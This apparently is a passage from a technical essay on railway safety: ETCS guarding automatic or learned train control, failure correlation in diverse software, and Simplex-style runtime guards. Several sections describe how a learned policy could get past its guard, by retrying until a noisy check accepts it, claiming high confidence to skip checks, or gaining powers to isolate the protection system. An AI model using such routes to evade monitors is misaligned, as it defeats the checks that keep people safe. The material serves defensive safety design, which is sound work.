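ERA, UNISIG and EEIG ERTMS Users Group's *ERTMS/ATO System Requirements Specification* (2023) leaves the method for choosing that speed to the supplier. A supplier could therefore use a learned policy to choose it, and ETCS would calculate its limits as before. The specification also forbids ATO from commanding the emergency brake. Engineers installing ATO must ensure that a brake command from the driver or a safety system overrides ATO's commands, and that ATO cannot apply power while the emergency brake is on.

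ETCS supervises ATO somewhat differently from how it supervises a human driver. According to ERA's *Automatic Driving (AD)*, a chapter of the ETCS driver's handbook, ETCS switches off its overspeed warnings when ATO is driving. As the train slows towards a lower speed limit or a stop, ETCS also omits the automatic service braking that may come before an emergency stop. The emergency limit still applies, but ATO only has to keep the train short of the point where the emergency brake would come on. It may therefore use the distance that ETCS leaves for a human to react, which was 178 metres in ERA's example.

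If ATO loses one of the conditions it needs to operate, such as valid data, it disengages and sounds a warning. For the next five seconds, it continues to follow its last speed plan but is not allowed to increase power. If the driver has not taken over and the condition has not returned by then, it applies the full service brake.

### Different safety levels for driving and protecting

The safety target for ETCS concerns one failure, in which the train exceeds the safe speed or distance given to the system. UNISIG's *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023) calls this the core hazard. The on-board equipment may cause it at most once in a billion hours, and the same limit applies to the trackside equipment in the area the train visits. A rate this low requires development to SIL 4. Together, the two limits allow each train one such failure in 500 million hours,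 or about 57,000 years. If 10,000 trains ran day and night, that would be one failure about every six years.

The target applies only if the information from the trackside is correct, and it doesn't cover the brakes, because ETCS orders braking but does not include the braking system. A train whose brakes are weaker than the computer assumes could pass its limit even if ETCS worked perfectly. In modes where ETCS receives only limited information, the driver carries more of the responsibility.

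ATO has no comparable target. EUG states that ATO "is not a safety critical system" and assigns any safety function it needs to other equipment, such as ETCS. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste, Viacava and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European rail research programme, reports that the designers assume "Basic Integrity" for the driving module. This grade is below SIL 1, whereas Railway-News gives SIL 2 as typical for automatic train operation. The main-line driving system under ETCS may therefore have no safety integrity level, while the system that limits it has the highest.

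How much this arrangement can safely cover depends on how much of the driver's job the railway automates. Engineers describe this with four grades of automation (GoA):

| Grade | Staff on the train | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver in the cab | The driver controls the train, under automatic protection |
| GoA2 | Driver in the cab | ATO drives and stops the train; the driver starts it, watches the track and takes over if something goes wrong |
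| GoA3 | Attendant on board | The train also departs automatically; the attendant may operate the doors and can take control in an emergency |
| GoA4 | Nobody who can operate the train | All train operation is automatic |

The 2023 European ATO specification covers only GoA2. At this level, the driver must check before departure that passengers have finished boarding and that nothing is in the way, and then keep watching the line. ETCS does not make these checks. At GoA3 and GoA4, other equipment or staff must take over the driver's duties described here.

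Foreste and colleagues examined what could happen at these two higher grades if the driving module or two related modules failed. Even after accounting for existing protection such as ETCS, they could not conclude that Basic Integrity was enough for the driving module, and they suggest that its design may have to change. Their analysis excludes the perception system that would detect obstacles, which a separate team was to assess. An earlier project had raised safety concerns about the driving module, and these remained unresolved in the later design because the designers and safety engineers had worked together so little.

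The remaining dangers come from duties that a driver used to perform and ETCS never did, not from ETCS failing to enforce its limits. ETCS's own figures also rely on drivers to a small extent. When UNISIG calculated the effect of a wrong indication on the cab display, it assumed that an alert driver would sometimes notice. A railway that removes the driver would have to check whether that assumption still matters.

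### What makes the driver replaceable

If a learned policy kept accelerating towards the end of a movement authority, ETCS would still protect the train by bringing it to an emergency stop, though the train would run late. This protection depends on ETCS having separate data, making its own calculations and having final control of the brake.

Because the data are separate, a wrong stopping point in ATO's timetable does not move the end of the movement authority. The track owner has to keep the two sets of line data consistent, and ATO disengages if it detects that its planned route disagrees with the balises ETCS expects. However, ETCS may also rely on data from the driver. On trains whose make-up varies, such as freight trains, the driver or another member of staff enters a figure for the train's braking power, and UNISIG calls the overall safety of ETCS "critically dependent" on the train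 data. If a wrong entry led the computer to expect a deceleration of 0.7 m/s² when the brakes could achieve only 0.6, a train stopping from 160 km/h could need 235 metres more than the computer had allowed. A railway that replaced the driver with a learned policy would therefore need another source for this figure. For trains of fixed make-up, engineers can store it in advance.

ATO makes its own estimate of the emergency braking point from the parameters ETCS sends, so that it can avoid reaching that point. ETCS never uses this estimate, so an error in it may trigger the emergency brake unnecessarily but cannot delay braking.

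ETCS has less absolute control over the brake with a human driver than with ATO. Under set procedures, a driver can override ETCS to pass the end of a movement authority, for instance when a signalling fault has stopped the train, and can also isolate the on-board equipment. The present specification doesn't allow ATO to do either. With no driver on board, the railway would have to give these powers to somebody else, such as staff in a control centre. If it gave them to the learned policy, the policy could disable the system that limits it.

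## What independence means and what it is worth in numbers

Engineers call a system such as ETCS independent of whoever drives the train. "Independent" can refer to at least five kinds of separation, and a system can have some without the others.

Suppose a train has two channels that serve only to brake for a red signal. Each has its own computer and power supply, and either can apply the emergency brake. One uses a neural network. The other, written by a different company, is a conventional program that measures the colour of the lamp. But both get their images from the same forward-facing camera. When low sun washes out a red lamp, neither channel detects red in the image, and neither brakes.

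| Kind of independence | What it protects against | What it is worth with one shared camera |
|---|---|---|
| Different sensed inputs | A blinded, dirty or misaligned sensor | Missing, so one bad image misleads both channels |
| Different computation | A mistake in one program or trained model | Helps when the image is good and only one channel misreads it |
| Different developers | A misunderstanding within one team | Helps only if the other team does not misunderstand the same thing |
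| Separate power and hardware | A power cut or a broken processor | Keeps the other channel running, but on the same bad image |
| Separate authority over the brake | One channel blocking the other's command | Lets either channel brake, though neither has a reason to |

This pair has four of the five kinds and still fails. A pair with different inputs could also fail. If the second channel received the signal's state by radio but had to send its brake command through the first channel's computer, a crash in that computer would block the command.

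A bad image that misleads both channels is a common-cause failure. CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), the new edition of the signalling standard, uses this term when several items that engineers would otherwise consider independent fail from a single cause. Shared inputs often cause such failures. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, mention the 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia. Airbus has long used separately designed software for flight control, but a poor algorithm for removing false spikes from one sensor's readings had no such backup.

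### Three ways to make a function fail-safe

*System Design Approach*, a guide by the chip manufacturer Microchip, explains the three approaches that EN 50129 accepts. In one of them, inherent fail-safety, a single component performs the function, and none of its credible failures is dangerous. A signalling relay that drops when it loses current can qualify if its makers can rule out contacts that stick. Computers cannot qualify so easily. According to the general industrial standard IEC 61508, which Microchip quotes, engineers cannot yet be confident enough in a single integrated circuit to use it alone at SIL 4.

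Under composite fail-safety, at least two independent items perform the function, and the system gives a permission, such as a green signal, only if they agree. *Interlocking in the Cloud* (Steffen, 2025) describes a current design in which at least two copies of the safety software run on separate processors, with different safety mechanisms, and a voter compares their results. A third copy lets the interlocking keep running if one of the others fails. Another railway platform, described by Gerstinger, Kantz and Scherrer, can also run on a single computer, but then needs a second, deliberately different version of the application, so that the computations differ even though they share hardware.

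Under reactive fail-safety, one item performs the function while a second, independent item monitors it for dangerous faults and forces the safe state when it detects one. The monitor can be slower and simpler than the item it checks. But the faulty item may give a wrong permission before the monitor reacts, so engineers have to show that detection and reaction together are quick enough.

None of these structures guarantees protection against a design mistake, because identical computers running the same program will share it. The Austrian interlocking Elektra deals with this by giving its two channels different jobs.

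### Elektra's second channel

Alcatel Austria began developing Elektra in 1985. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) describes its two channels of different design and the triplicated hardware that keeps the system working when a computer fails.

The first channel does the ordinary work of an interlocking. The second checks the first channel's decisions against its own, separately written safety rules. A command takes effect only if both channels agree to it.

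Suppose a mistake in the first channel's program causes it to skip the check on one section of a route, and a wagon is standing there. The first channel would then clear the signal. The second channel applies a rule that no signal may clear while a section of its route is occupied, so it would block this. It would fail in the same way only if its developers had got that rule wrong. Two teams that each wrote a full route-setting program could more easily mishandle the same difficult detail, because they would be solving the same problem.

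Littlewood and Rushby recommend a similar division of work, in which a monitor checks properties taken directly from the system's safety argument, because the detailed requirements may be wrong. But channels with different rules can still fail together if they share inputs. If both channels relied on a track circuit that wrongly showed the wagon's section as clear, both would approve the command.

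### How often separately written programs fail together

A simpler idea, called N-version programming, is to have several teams each write their own version of a program and use the majority result. If three versions each fail once in a thousand cases, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a million. By the mid-1980s Swedish State Railways was running two programs side by side to control signals and points around Gothenburg, and turned the signals red if their results differed.

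*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the failures are independent. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile, based on fifteen conditions, many of them geometrical. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Each program got a different set, because a common set would have filtered out faults that the programs shared.

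Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the corresponding output of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, and the worst failed 9,656 times. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, calculates from these failure rates that independent programs would have produced about 127 cases in which two or more failed together. There were 1,255, about ten times as many and about a hundred standard deviations above the prediction, so chance cannot explain the difference. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

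A shared education does not explain it either, since each common fault Knight and Leveson analysed appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds numbers. Others remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that this is also true at 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought that people working separately tend to make mistakes at the same difficult places, and they did not blame the specification for these faults.

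In the experiment, students wrote programs of at most about a thousand lines for only one problem. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers cannot calculate the benefit of voting by assuming that the programs fail independently, but they did not conclude that voting is useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The study used five coding tools and 23 language models to write programs in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million cases. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 joint failures would have been expected, but there were 429. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.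 The most common mistake was to calculate the circle passing through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. But when two programs in a group made the same mistake, they outvoted the third. Ron and colleagues list shared training data among the things that could link the programs' failures. A railway that bought a second perception network from another supplier would face the same problem, because different companies may train their networks on similar images, and the networks may then fail on the same scenes.

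### The covariance of difficulty

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) argue in *Modelling software design diversity* that probabilities are appropriate for design faults as well as for worn-out parts. A program with a mistake in it fails every time the same inputs recur, but its failures are still uncertain because nobody can predict when those inputs will occur.

Some situations are harder than others. Let θ_A(x) be the chance that a channel developed by method A fails in situation x, and θ_B(x) the same for method B. Averaged over all the situations that arise in service, these give the overall failure probabilities p_A and p_B. In any one situation, two separately developed channels fail together with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). Littlewood and Miller averaged this product over all situations in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), and the result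 is

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance of the two difficulties. It is positive if situations that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other, negative if they tend to be easy for the other, and zero if there is no tendency either way.

Suppose that 1 per cent of situations are hard, that each channel independently fails in a tenth of those, and that neither ever fails in the rest. Each channel then fails in 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all situations, or once in 1,000. In a hard situation both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so over all situations they fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000. Multiplying the two overall failure rates would instead give once in a million. The difference, 0.000099, is the covariance, and it makes up almost all of the actual joint failure rate. Adding the second channel therefore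 cuts failures by a factor of ten instead of a thousand.

The result depends on how much the channels' hard situations overlap. In the next table, 1 per cent of situations are still hard for each channel, but not necessarily the same 1 per cent.

| Share of channel A's hard situations that are also hard for B | Both fail |
|---|---|
| All | Once in 10,000 |
| Half | Once in 20,000 |
| One in ten | Once in 100,000 |
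| One in a hundred (overlap by chance alone) | Once in 1,000,000 |
| None | Never |

Engineers gain much only if they remove most of the overlap, and changing the sensor is a more promising way to do that than changing the programmer. Low sun makes a signal hard to read for any program that uses a camera, but it does not affect an axle counter. In principle, different methods can even fail together less often than independent ones would. In *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012) call it a moot point whether engineers can achieve this in practice, and doubt that anyone could be certain of having done so for a particular pair.

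Engineers sometimes multiply the failure probabilities of two channels even when the channels may not fail independently. Littlewood and Povyakalo discussed one such case with people licensing a real two-channel protection system. The engineers claimed failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² for the channels and 10⁻⁶ for the system, and argued that both channel figures were cautious enough to cover any modest dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that neither the amount of caution nor the amount of dependence is known, so the first cannot be assumed to offset the second.

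They propose that assessors instead state how confident they are that the channels fail together no more often than independent channels would. Suppose two channels each fail once in 1,000, and an assessor is 90 per cent confident. In the remaining 10 per cent of cases, the channels could at worst always fail together. The assessor must therefore allow for a failure probability of 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 10⁻³, or about one in 10,000, which is about 100 times higher than the one in a million that independence would give.

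Testing the complete system can recover some of it. After 2,000 demands (occasions on which the system has to act) without a failure, the figure improves to about 2 in 100,000. But an assessor with the same initial doubt would need 43,667 demands without a failure to support a claim of one in a million for channels that fail once in 10,000 and once in 1,000 demands.

### A channel simple enough to be perfect

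Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which engineers may multiply two small probabilities. Littlewood had worked on the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Two systems there can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too much for anyone to claim it has no faults, so its developers had to show only that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler. Engineers can plausibly claim that the design of a system like that has no dangerous faults.

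Channel A is the complex one and channel B the simple one. B is perfect if it will never fail to act when safety requires it, however long it runs, even if it has other defects. Nobody can be certain that B is perfect, so p_B now stands for the probability that it is not. We can picture p_B as the share of programs that would contain at least one dangerous fault if many teams developed B for the same task by the same process. As before, p_A is the probability that A fails on a given demand.

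Littlewood and Rushby prove that the system fails on a demand with probability of at most p_A × p_B. The argument has four steps.

1. Either channel can bring the system to its safe state. The system therefore survives a demand if A succeeds or if B is perfect.
2. For the system to fail, A must fail on this demand and B must be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does.
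3. B's perfection does not vary from one demand to the next. Its developers either left a dangerous fault in it or they didn't. Once p_A is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere does not change the chance that A fails on this particular demand.
4. The two events are therefore independent, and the probability that both are true is p_A × p_B.

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains the third step with two urns. One contains all the demands the system could face, and the other contains all the programs that B's developers could have written. Drawing a faulty program from the second urn does not affect which demand is drawn from the first.

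Suppose A fails on one demand in 100 and there is one chance in 1,000 that B is imperfect. The probability that the system fails on a demand is then at most 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. This figure averages over the possibilities that B is perfect and that it is imperfect. The system never fails from a design fault if B is perfect, but it may be no better than A alone, failing on one demand in 100, if B is imperfect.

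The figure of 0.001 must be a probability of imperfection. If an engineer knew only that B fails on one demand in 1,000, those failures might all come on demands where A fails too. The system could then fail on one demand in 1,000, which is a hundred times the product.

The proof uses only A's failure rate, so A can be a learned policy. By the rule of three, about 300 demands without a failure are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that A fails less than once in 100. The demands must be representative of those in service, and developers who retrain the policy must measure it again, but they do not have to repeat the work on B. Channel B could not be a learned system with present methods, because its developers would have to argue that it has no dangerous faults. Littlewood and Rushby expect that argument to rest on a very simple design, mathematical proof or preferably both. If both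 channels are learned, engineers have to use the covariance formula, and they have no good way to find the covariance.

The result also applies to a guard that continuously monitors a controller, with A's failure rate per hour replacing its failures per demand. The camera-driven policy discussed earlier, whose camera is right 99 times in 100, would dangerously misread signals at a rate of roughly 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. A guard with its own source of information and a 0.001 probability of imperfection would reduce this to at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, in the range of SIL 2. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible. Even at 10⁻⁴, the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, in the range of SIL 3. To reach SIL 4 with this policy, a railway would need stronger evidence about the guard or a better policy.

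### What the bound depends on

The calculation assumes that engineers have identified the right critical property. If they haven't, a guard that checks its property perfectly can still do harm. In May 1997 the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had triggered a reset after receiving data that showed the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor's designers had thought such a rate impossible and treated it as a sign of a faulty data connection. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did what its requirements specified.

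The inputs must also be sound, and this is where common causes enter the arithmetic. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the probability that something shared, such as a sensor or a misunderstood requirement, defeats both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, which is also the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. In the worked example, that doubles the total to 2 × 10⁻⁵. If engineers improved both p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴, the product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. If the two channels share a camera that makes one red signal in 1,000 unreadable, C is at least 0.001, a hundred times the product in the worked example, and proofs about channel B's program cannot reduce it.

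Finally, either channel must be able to reach the safe state by itself. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying to London lost power in two engines because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel between tanks. Both had faults, and the one in charge could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and computed a low-fuel warning independently, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore that device unless both control computers had failed completely. The device therefore could not alert the crew by itself.

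Littlewood and Rushby leave hardware failures out of the calculation because engineers understand them better and, in their view, they contribute less than design faults. Adding them is straightforward if the channels share no equipment. For example, if B's hardware were out of action and undetected on one demand in 10,000, this would add 0.01 × 0.0001, or one system failure in a million demands. Fail-safe design reduces this contribution by turning most hardware faults into stops.

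The bound does not include the harm done by those stops, because it covers only failures to act when the system should have. Since either channel can stop the train, their false alarms add up. If A caused twelve needless stops a year and B caused one, passengers would have thirteen. A guard that kept the brakes on permanently would be perfect by the definition used so far. Littlewood and Rushby therefore give B a separate probability of imperfection for needless interventions and weigh it against the harm such an intervention does. On a train the harm is usually a delay, but on the A300 a needless intervention made the pilots lose their instruments in the middle of a stall.

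Littlewood and Rushby think the A340's designers probably made the warning computer ignore the fuel monitor to avoid needless warnings, since the control computers had more sensors and could normally assess the fuel better. If so, an attempt to reduce false alarms removed the monitor's independence.

### When the two probabilities are uncertain

The proof treats p_A and p_B as known numbers, but assessors have only estimates, which may be linked. If A fails during testing, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the task, and so lose confidence in B as well.

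Because of this link, the product of the average estimates is too optimistic. Suppose an assessor thinks the developers are equally likely to have understood the task well or badly. If they understood it well, p_A is 0.002 and p_B is 0.0002; if badly, they are 0.018 and 0.0018. The averages are 0.01 and 0.001, as in the worked example, and their product is 10⁻⁵. But the average of the two possible products is 1.64 × 10⁻⁵, 64 per cent higher.

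One remedy is to put all such shared doubts into C, which is partly why Littlewood and Rushby chose a cautious value for it. They also report a later result by Littlewood and Povyakalo, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", which needs no assumption about how the estimates are linked. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent sure that p_B is below 10⁻⁴. The doubts of 5 and 10 per cent add up to 15, so the assessor can be at least 85 per cent sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. This does not give an expected failure rate, which also depends on how high the failure rate would be in the other 15 per cent of cases.

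Perfection is also hard to support by testing. A channel that has run for years without failing may be perfect, or it may have a fault that shows itself extremely rarely. Zhao and colleagues had found in earlier work that, under the most cautious assumptions, even an endless run of successes would not increase an assessor's confidence in perfection. They therefore replaced perfection with near-perfection. A channel is near-perfect if its probability of failure on a demand is below some small number ε. With p_B now standing for the probability that B is not even near-perfect, the bound becomes

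P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing ε so that a near-perfect channel would probably never fail in its working life. A reactor protection system might face two demands a year for fifty years. For a 99 per cent chance of no failure in those hundred demands, ε should be about 10⁻⁴. With p_A at 0.01 and p_B at 0.001, the system's bound is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, nearly all of it from ε.

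Train protection would need a much smaller ε, because a fleet makes far more demands on it. If each of 1,000 trains needed the protection to act once a month for thirty years, there would be 360,000 demands, and ε would have to be about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which would again give a bound close to 10⁻⁵. Testing alone would take about 100 million demands without a failure to show that a channel fails so rarely, so most of the evidence would have to come from the simplicity of the design and from proof.

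## What a guard can and cannot guarantee

The calculations so far cover how often a guard fails at its task. Some tasks are impossible for any guard, even one with no faults.

### Preventing something and achieving something

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that if a monitor can only watch a program step by step and halt it before a forbidden step, it can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that some specified bad thing never happens. Every violation occurs at a definite moment, and nothing later can undo it. "The train never passes the end of its movement authority" is a safety property, so a guard can watch for the step that would break it.

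"The train eventually reaches its destination" is a goal, not a safety property. A train that has not arrived yet may still arrive, so the guard can never establish a violation, and halting the train would not help. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block everything the seller does except delivering the goods, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller may do nothing. Likewise, a train that never leaves the depot obeys every limit that train protection enforces.

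"The train leaves the tunnel within ten minutes" is a safety property, because the train has definitely broken it once ten minutes have passed. A halting monitor still cannot enforce this deadline, because time keeps passing after the train stops. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore separates the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. The paper's monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failure, because it can block logins. It cannot enforce a rule that every request must receive an answer within three time units, because it cannot block the passage of time.

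Engineers can sometimes turn part of a goal into a property that a guard can enforce. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that guards for self-driving cars mostly check for local dangers, such as a collision or leaving the road. It proposes also checking that each command leaves the car able to pass its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A guard can enforce the condition that the destination is still within reach, because that condition fails at a definite moment, but the policy still has to complete the journey.

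### A trusted controller behind an untrusted one

A guard can cut a moving train's power and apply the brakes, but the train will still travel several hundred metres, so the guard has to act while there is still room to stop.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but a collision is now inevitable. They distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state in which the car has not hit the wall, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which it can still stop. For a car at distance d from the wall, with speed v and maximum deceleration a, the safe set consists of the states in which

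v² ≤ 2ad

A guard has to intervene at the edge of the safe set. The formula is the braking distance v²/2a from the ETCS calculation, rearranged.

The standard way to build such a guard is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered in the 1990s. It combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified fallback controller, and a switch between them. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. The fast program can rearrange the items in a list but cannot add, remove or change any. When it finishes, a simple one-pass check shows whether the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, even if a person does the fast program's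 job.

A vehicle's guard often cannot tell whether a command is correct in this sense, so the switch checks whether the fallback could still recover the vehicle after the command, which is easier to determine. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal controller and a simpler one based on control laws that had been used on the Boeing 747 for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the simpler one can handle. ETCS has the same structure, with the driver or ATO as the untrusted controller and the emergency brake as the fallback.

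Two variants, shielding and control barrier functions, intervene differently. Shielding removes unsafe actions from a policy's choices, often while the policy is still learning by trial and error. A control barrier function is a formula whose value is positive inside the safe set and falls to zero at its edge. At each moment, the guard finds the command closest to the policy's own that keeps this value from falling too quickly, so it corrects the policy gradually instead of taking over.

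*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on Simplex to supervise learned controllers in operation. The fallback, like Littlewood and Rushby's simple channel, cannot at present be a learned system. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues think it unlikely that any learned model for a real-world task is perfect, because people find failures in such models too easily (*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, 2023).

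The fallback's abilities also limit what the learned controller may do. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) kept a mobile robot safe when they injected faults and when a learned controller drove it. But the robot could move freely only within the region from which a fallback was certified to recover it. To enlarge this region, they gave the robot several fallback controllers and recalculated the region as conditions changed.

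All these guarantees apply to a mathematical model of the vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues warn that they become invalid if the real vehicle differs significantly from the model. For example, a train on wet rails may decelerate more slowly than assumed. Engineers can reduce this danger by calculating with a range of possible values, as ETCS does with its margins. Hobbs and colleagues also advise against adding a guard where a simple controller would do the whole job, because the guard adds parts that can fail and work for the certifying authority.

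### Retrying until the guard agrees

A learned system may generate fifty plans and carry out the first one its guard accepts. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie et al., 2026) shows that this can make a guard fail even when its individual checks are quite good. Accounts of Simplex usually assume that the controller proposes only one command at a time.

In their example, the guard wrongly accepts an unsafe action 5 per cent of the time. Every action the policy proposes happens to be unsafe, and the guard tests each one with a separate noisy measurement. The chance that it correctly rejects all of the first k proposals is 0.95ᵏ, so the chance that it has accepted an unsafe one by then is

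1 − 0.95ᵏ

The chance that at least one unsafe command gets past the guard is 40 per cent after 10 tries and 92 per cent after 50. Retrying after each rejection is enough to cause this, even if the policy is not searching for weaknesses in the guard.

The result depends on the tests being independent. If the guard based every test on the same measurement and always made the same mistake, 50 tries would be no more dangerous than one. If the mistakes never coincided, the risk would reach 100 per cent after 20 tries. Engineers can therefore learn little about a system that retries from the error rate of a single check, unless they know how the errors are related.

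Letting learned software propose another action after a rejection is harmless if the check never accepts an unsafe action. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for self-driving cars that allows one retry. When the guard rejects an action, it reports which limits the action broke, and the software proposes another. If the new proposal also breaks a limit, the guard takes its own safe action. The proof that this is safe assumes that every action that passes the check is within the limits, so it would not hold for a statistical check with a 5 per cent error rate.

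### Approving a whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to have the guard work out a set of permitted actions before it considers any proposal. The guard fails if the set contains even one unsafe action, and engineers have to limit the probability of that. An unsafe proposal can get through only if it is in the set, so repeated proposals do not make failure more likely. Wan and colleagues also prove that no weaker condition would cover every possible policy. The worst policy would have access to the true situation and propose an unsafe action whenever the set contained one, so unsafe actions would get through exactly as often as the guard failed.

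The guard permits only actions that are safe in every state of the world that its measurements cannot rule out. Similarly, ETCS calculates a braking curve that allows for the largest permitted measurement errors, and accepts any speed below that curve. A policy that tried fifty speeds would be no more likely to get a dangerous one accepted than a policy that tried one. The remaining risk is that the true position or speed lies outside the assumed range.

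Engineers have to calculate the risk that any true value falls outside its measured range, taking all the measurements together. If a guard uses thirteen independent measurements and each has a range that contains the true value 95 per cent of the time, all thirteen ranges contain their true values only about half the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51).

Risk also builds up over time. If a guard makes ten decisions a second and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of permitting something unsafe, the risks for an hour add up to as much as 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is too high even for SIL 1. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the measurement risk for the whole run at once, and computing the permitted set by a fixed calculation that adds no random error of its own. The probability that the system ever breaks its safety property during the run is then at most

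Γ + η

Here Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the assumed range, and η is the probability that the design-stage safety argument fails, including the argument that the fallback works.

Neither term depends on the policy. Wan and colleagues' proof covers every possible policy, even one that is given the exact measurement errors and designed to cause an accident. A railway could therefore retrain its policy, or replace it in the middle of a journey, without repeating the safety argument. This guarantee is stronger than Littlewood and Rushby's bound of p_A × p_B, which includes the policy's failure rate and so requires new measurements after each retraining. A worse policy would still cause more delays, because the guard would use the fallback more often.

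The proof requires that the policy can reach the controls only through the guard, a condition Wan and colleagues call no bypass. The system carries out a proposal only if it is in the permitted set, and otherwise uses the fallback. If the policy could send commands directly to the motors and brakes even one time in a hundred, the guard would not limit what it did those times. Similarly, Schneider's monitor must receive every relevant step the program takes, and the program must be unable to alter the monitor.

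A shortcut that looks sensible can let the policy bypass the guard. For example, if the guard skips its check whenever the policy reports high confidence, a policy that always reports high confidence is never checked. The guard can safely use the policy's suggestions to remove actions from the permitted set, but not to add any.

Wan and colleagues analyse only one guard on one path to the controls. If a train had one guard for its motors and another for its doors, engineers would need a further argument that the two are safe together, because whether it is safe to open the doors depends on what the motor guard lets the train do.

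### When two situations look the same

A guard can compute a useful set of safe actions only if its measurements distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones. Wan and colleagues derive a limit on what any guard can achieve without such measurements.

A track circuit and a fallen tree make a simple example. The tree lies across the line but has neither broken a rail nor connected the two rails electrically. The action in question is to proceed at full speed, which is safe on a clear line and unsafe if the tree is there. Three quantities describe the guard:

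- Unsafe admission, α, is the probability that it permits full speed when the tree is there.
- Lost usefulness, β, is the probability that it refuses full speed when the line is clear.
- Distinguishability, δ, measures how different its readings are in the two situations. It is the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any reading or group of readings. If the readings follow the same pattern with and without the tree, δ is 0. If no reading can occur in both situations, δ is 1.

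The limit follows in three steps.

1. On a clear line, the guard permits full speed with probability 1 − β.
2. The guard bases its decision only on its readings, apart from any random choice of its own. The probability that it gives permission can therefore differ between the two situations by at most δ.
3. With the tree on the line, it must then permit full speed with probability at least 1 − β − δ. This probability is what α measures, so

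α + β + δ ≥ 1

The track circuit gives the same reading with and without the tree, so δ is 0 and α + β must be at least 1. A guard that permits full speed whenever the circuit shows a clear section has α = 1 and β = 0, so it permits full speed towards every such tree. A guard that never permits full speed has α = 0 and β = 1. A guard that decides by tossing a coin has α = β = 1/2. More readings or a more reliable circuit would not help, because even a perfect track circuit gives the same reading in both situations.

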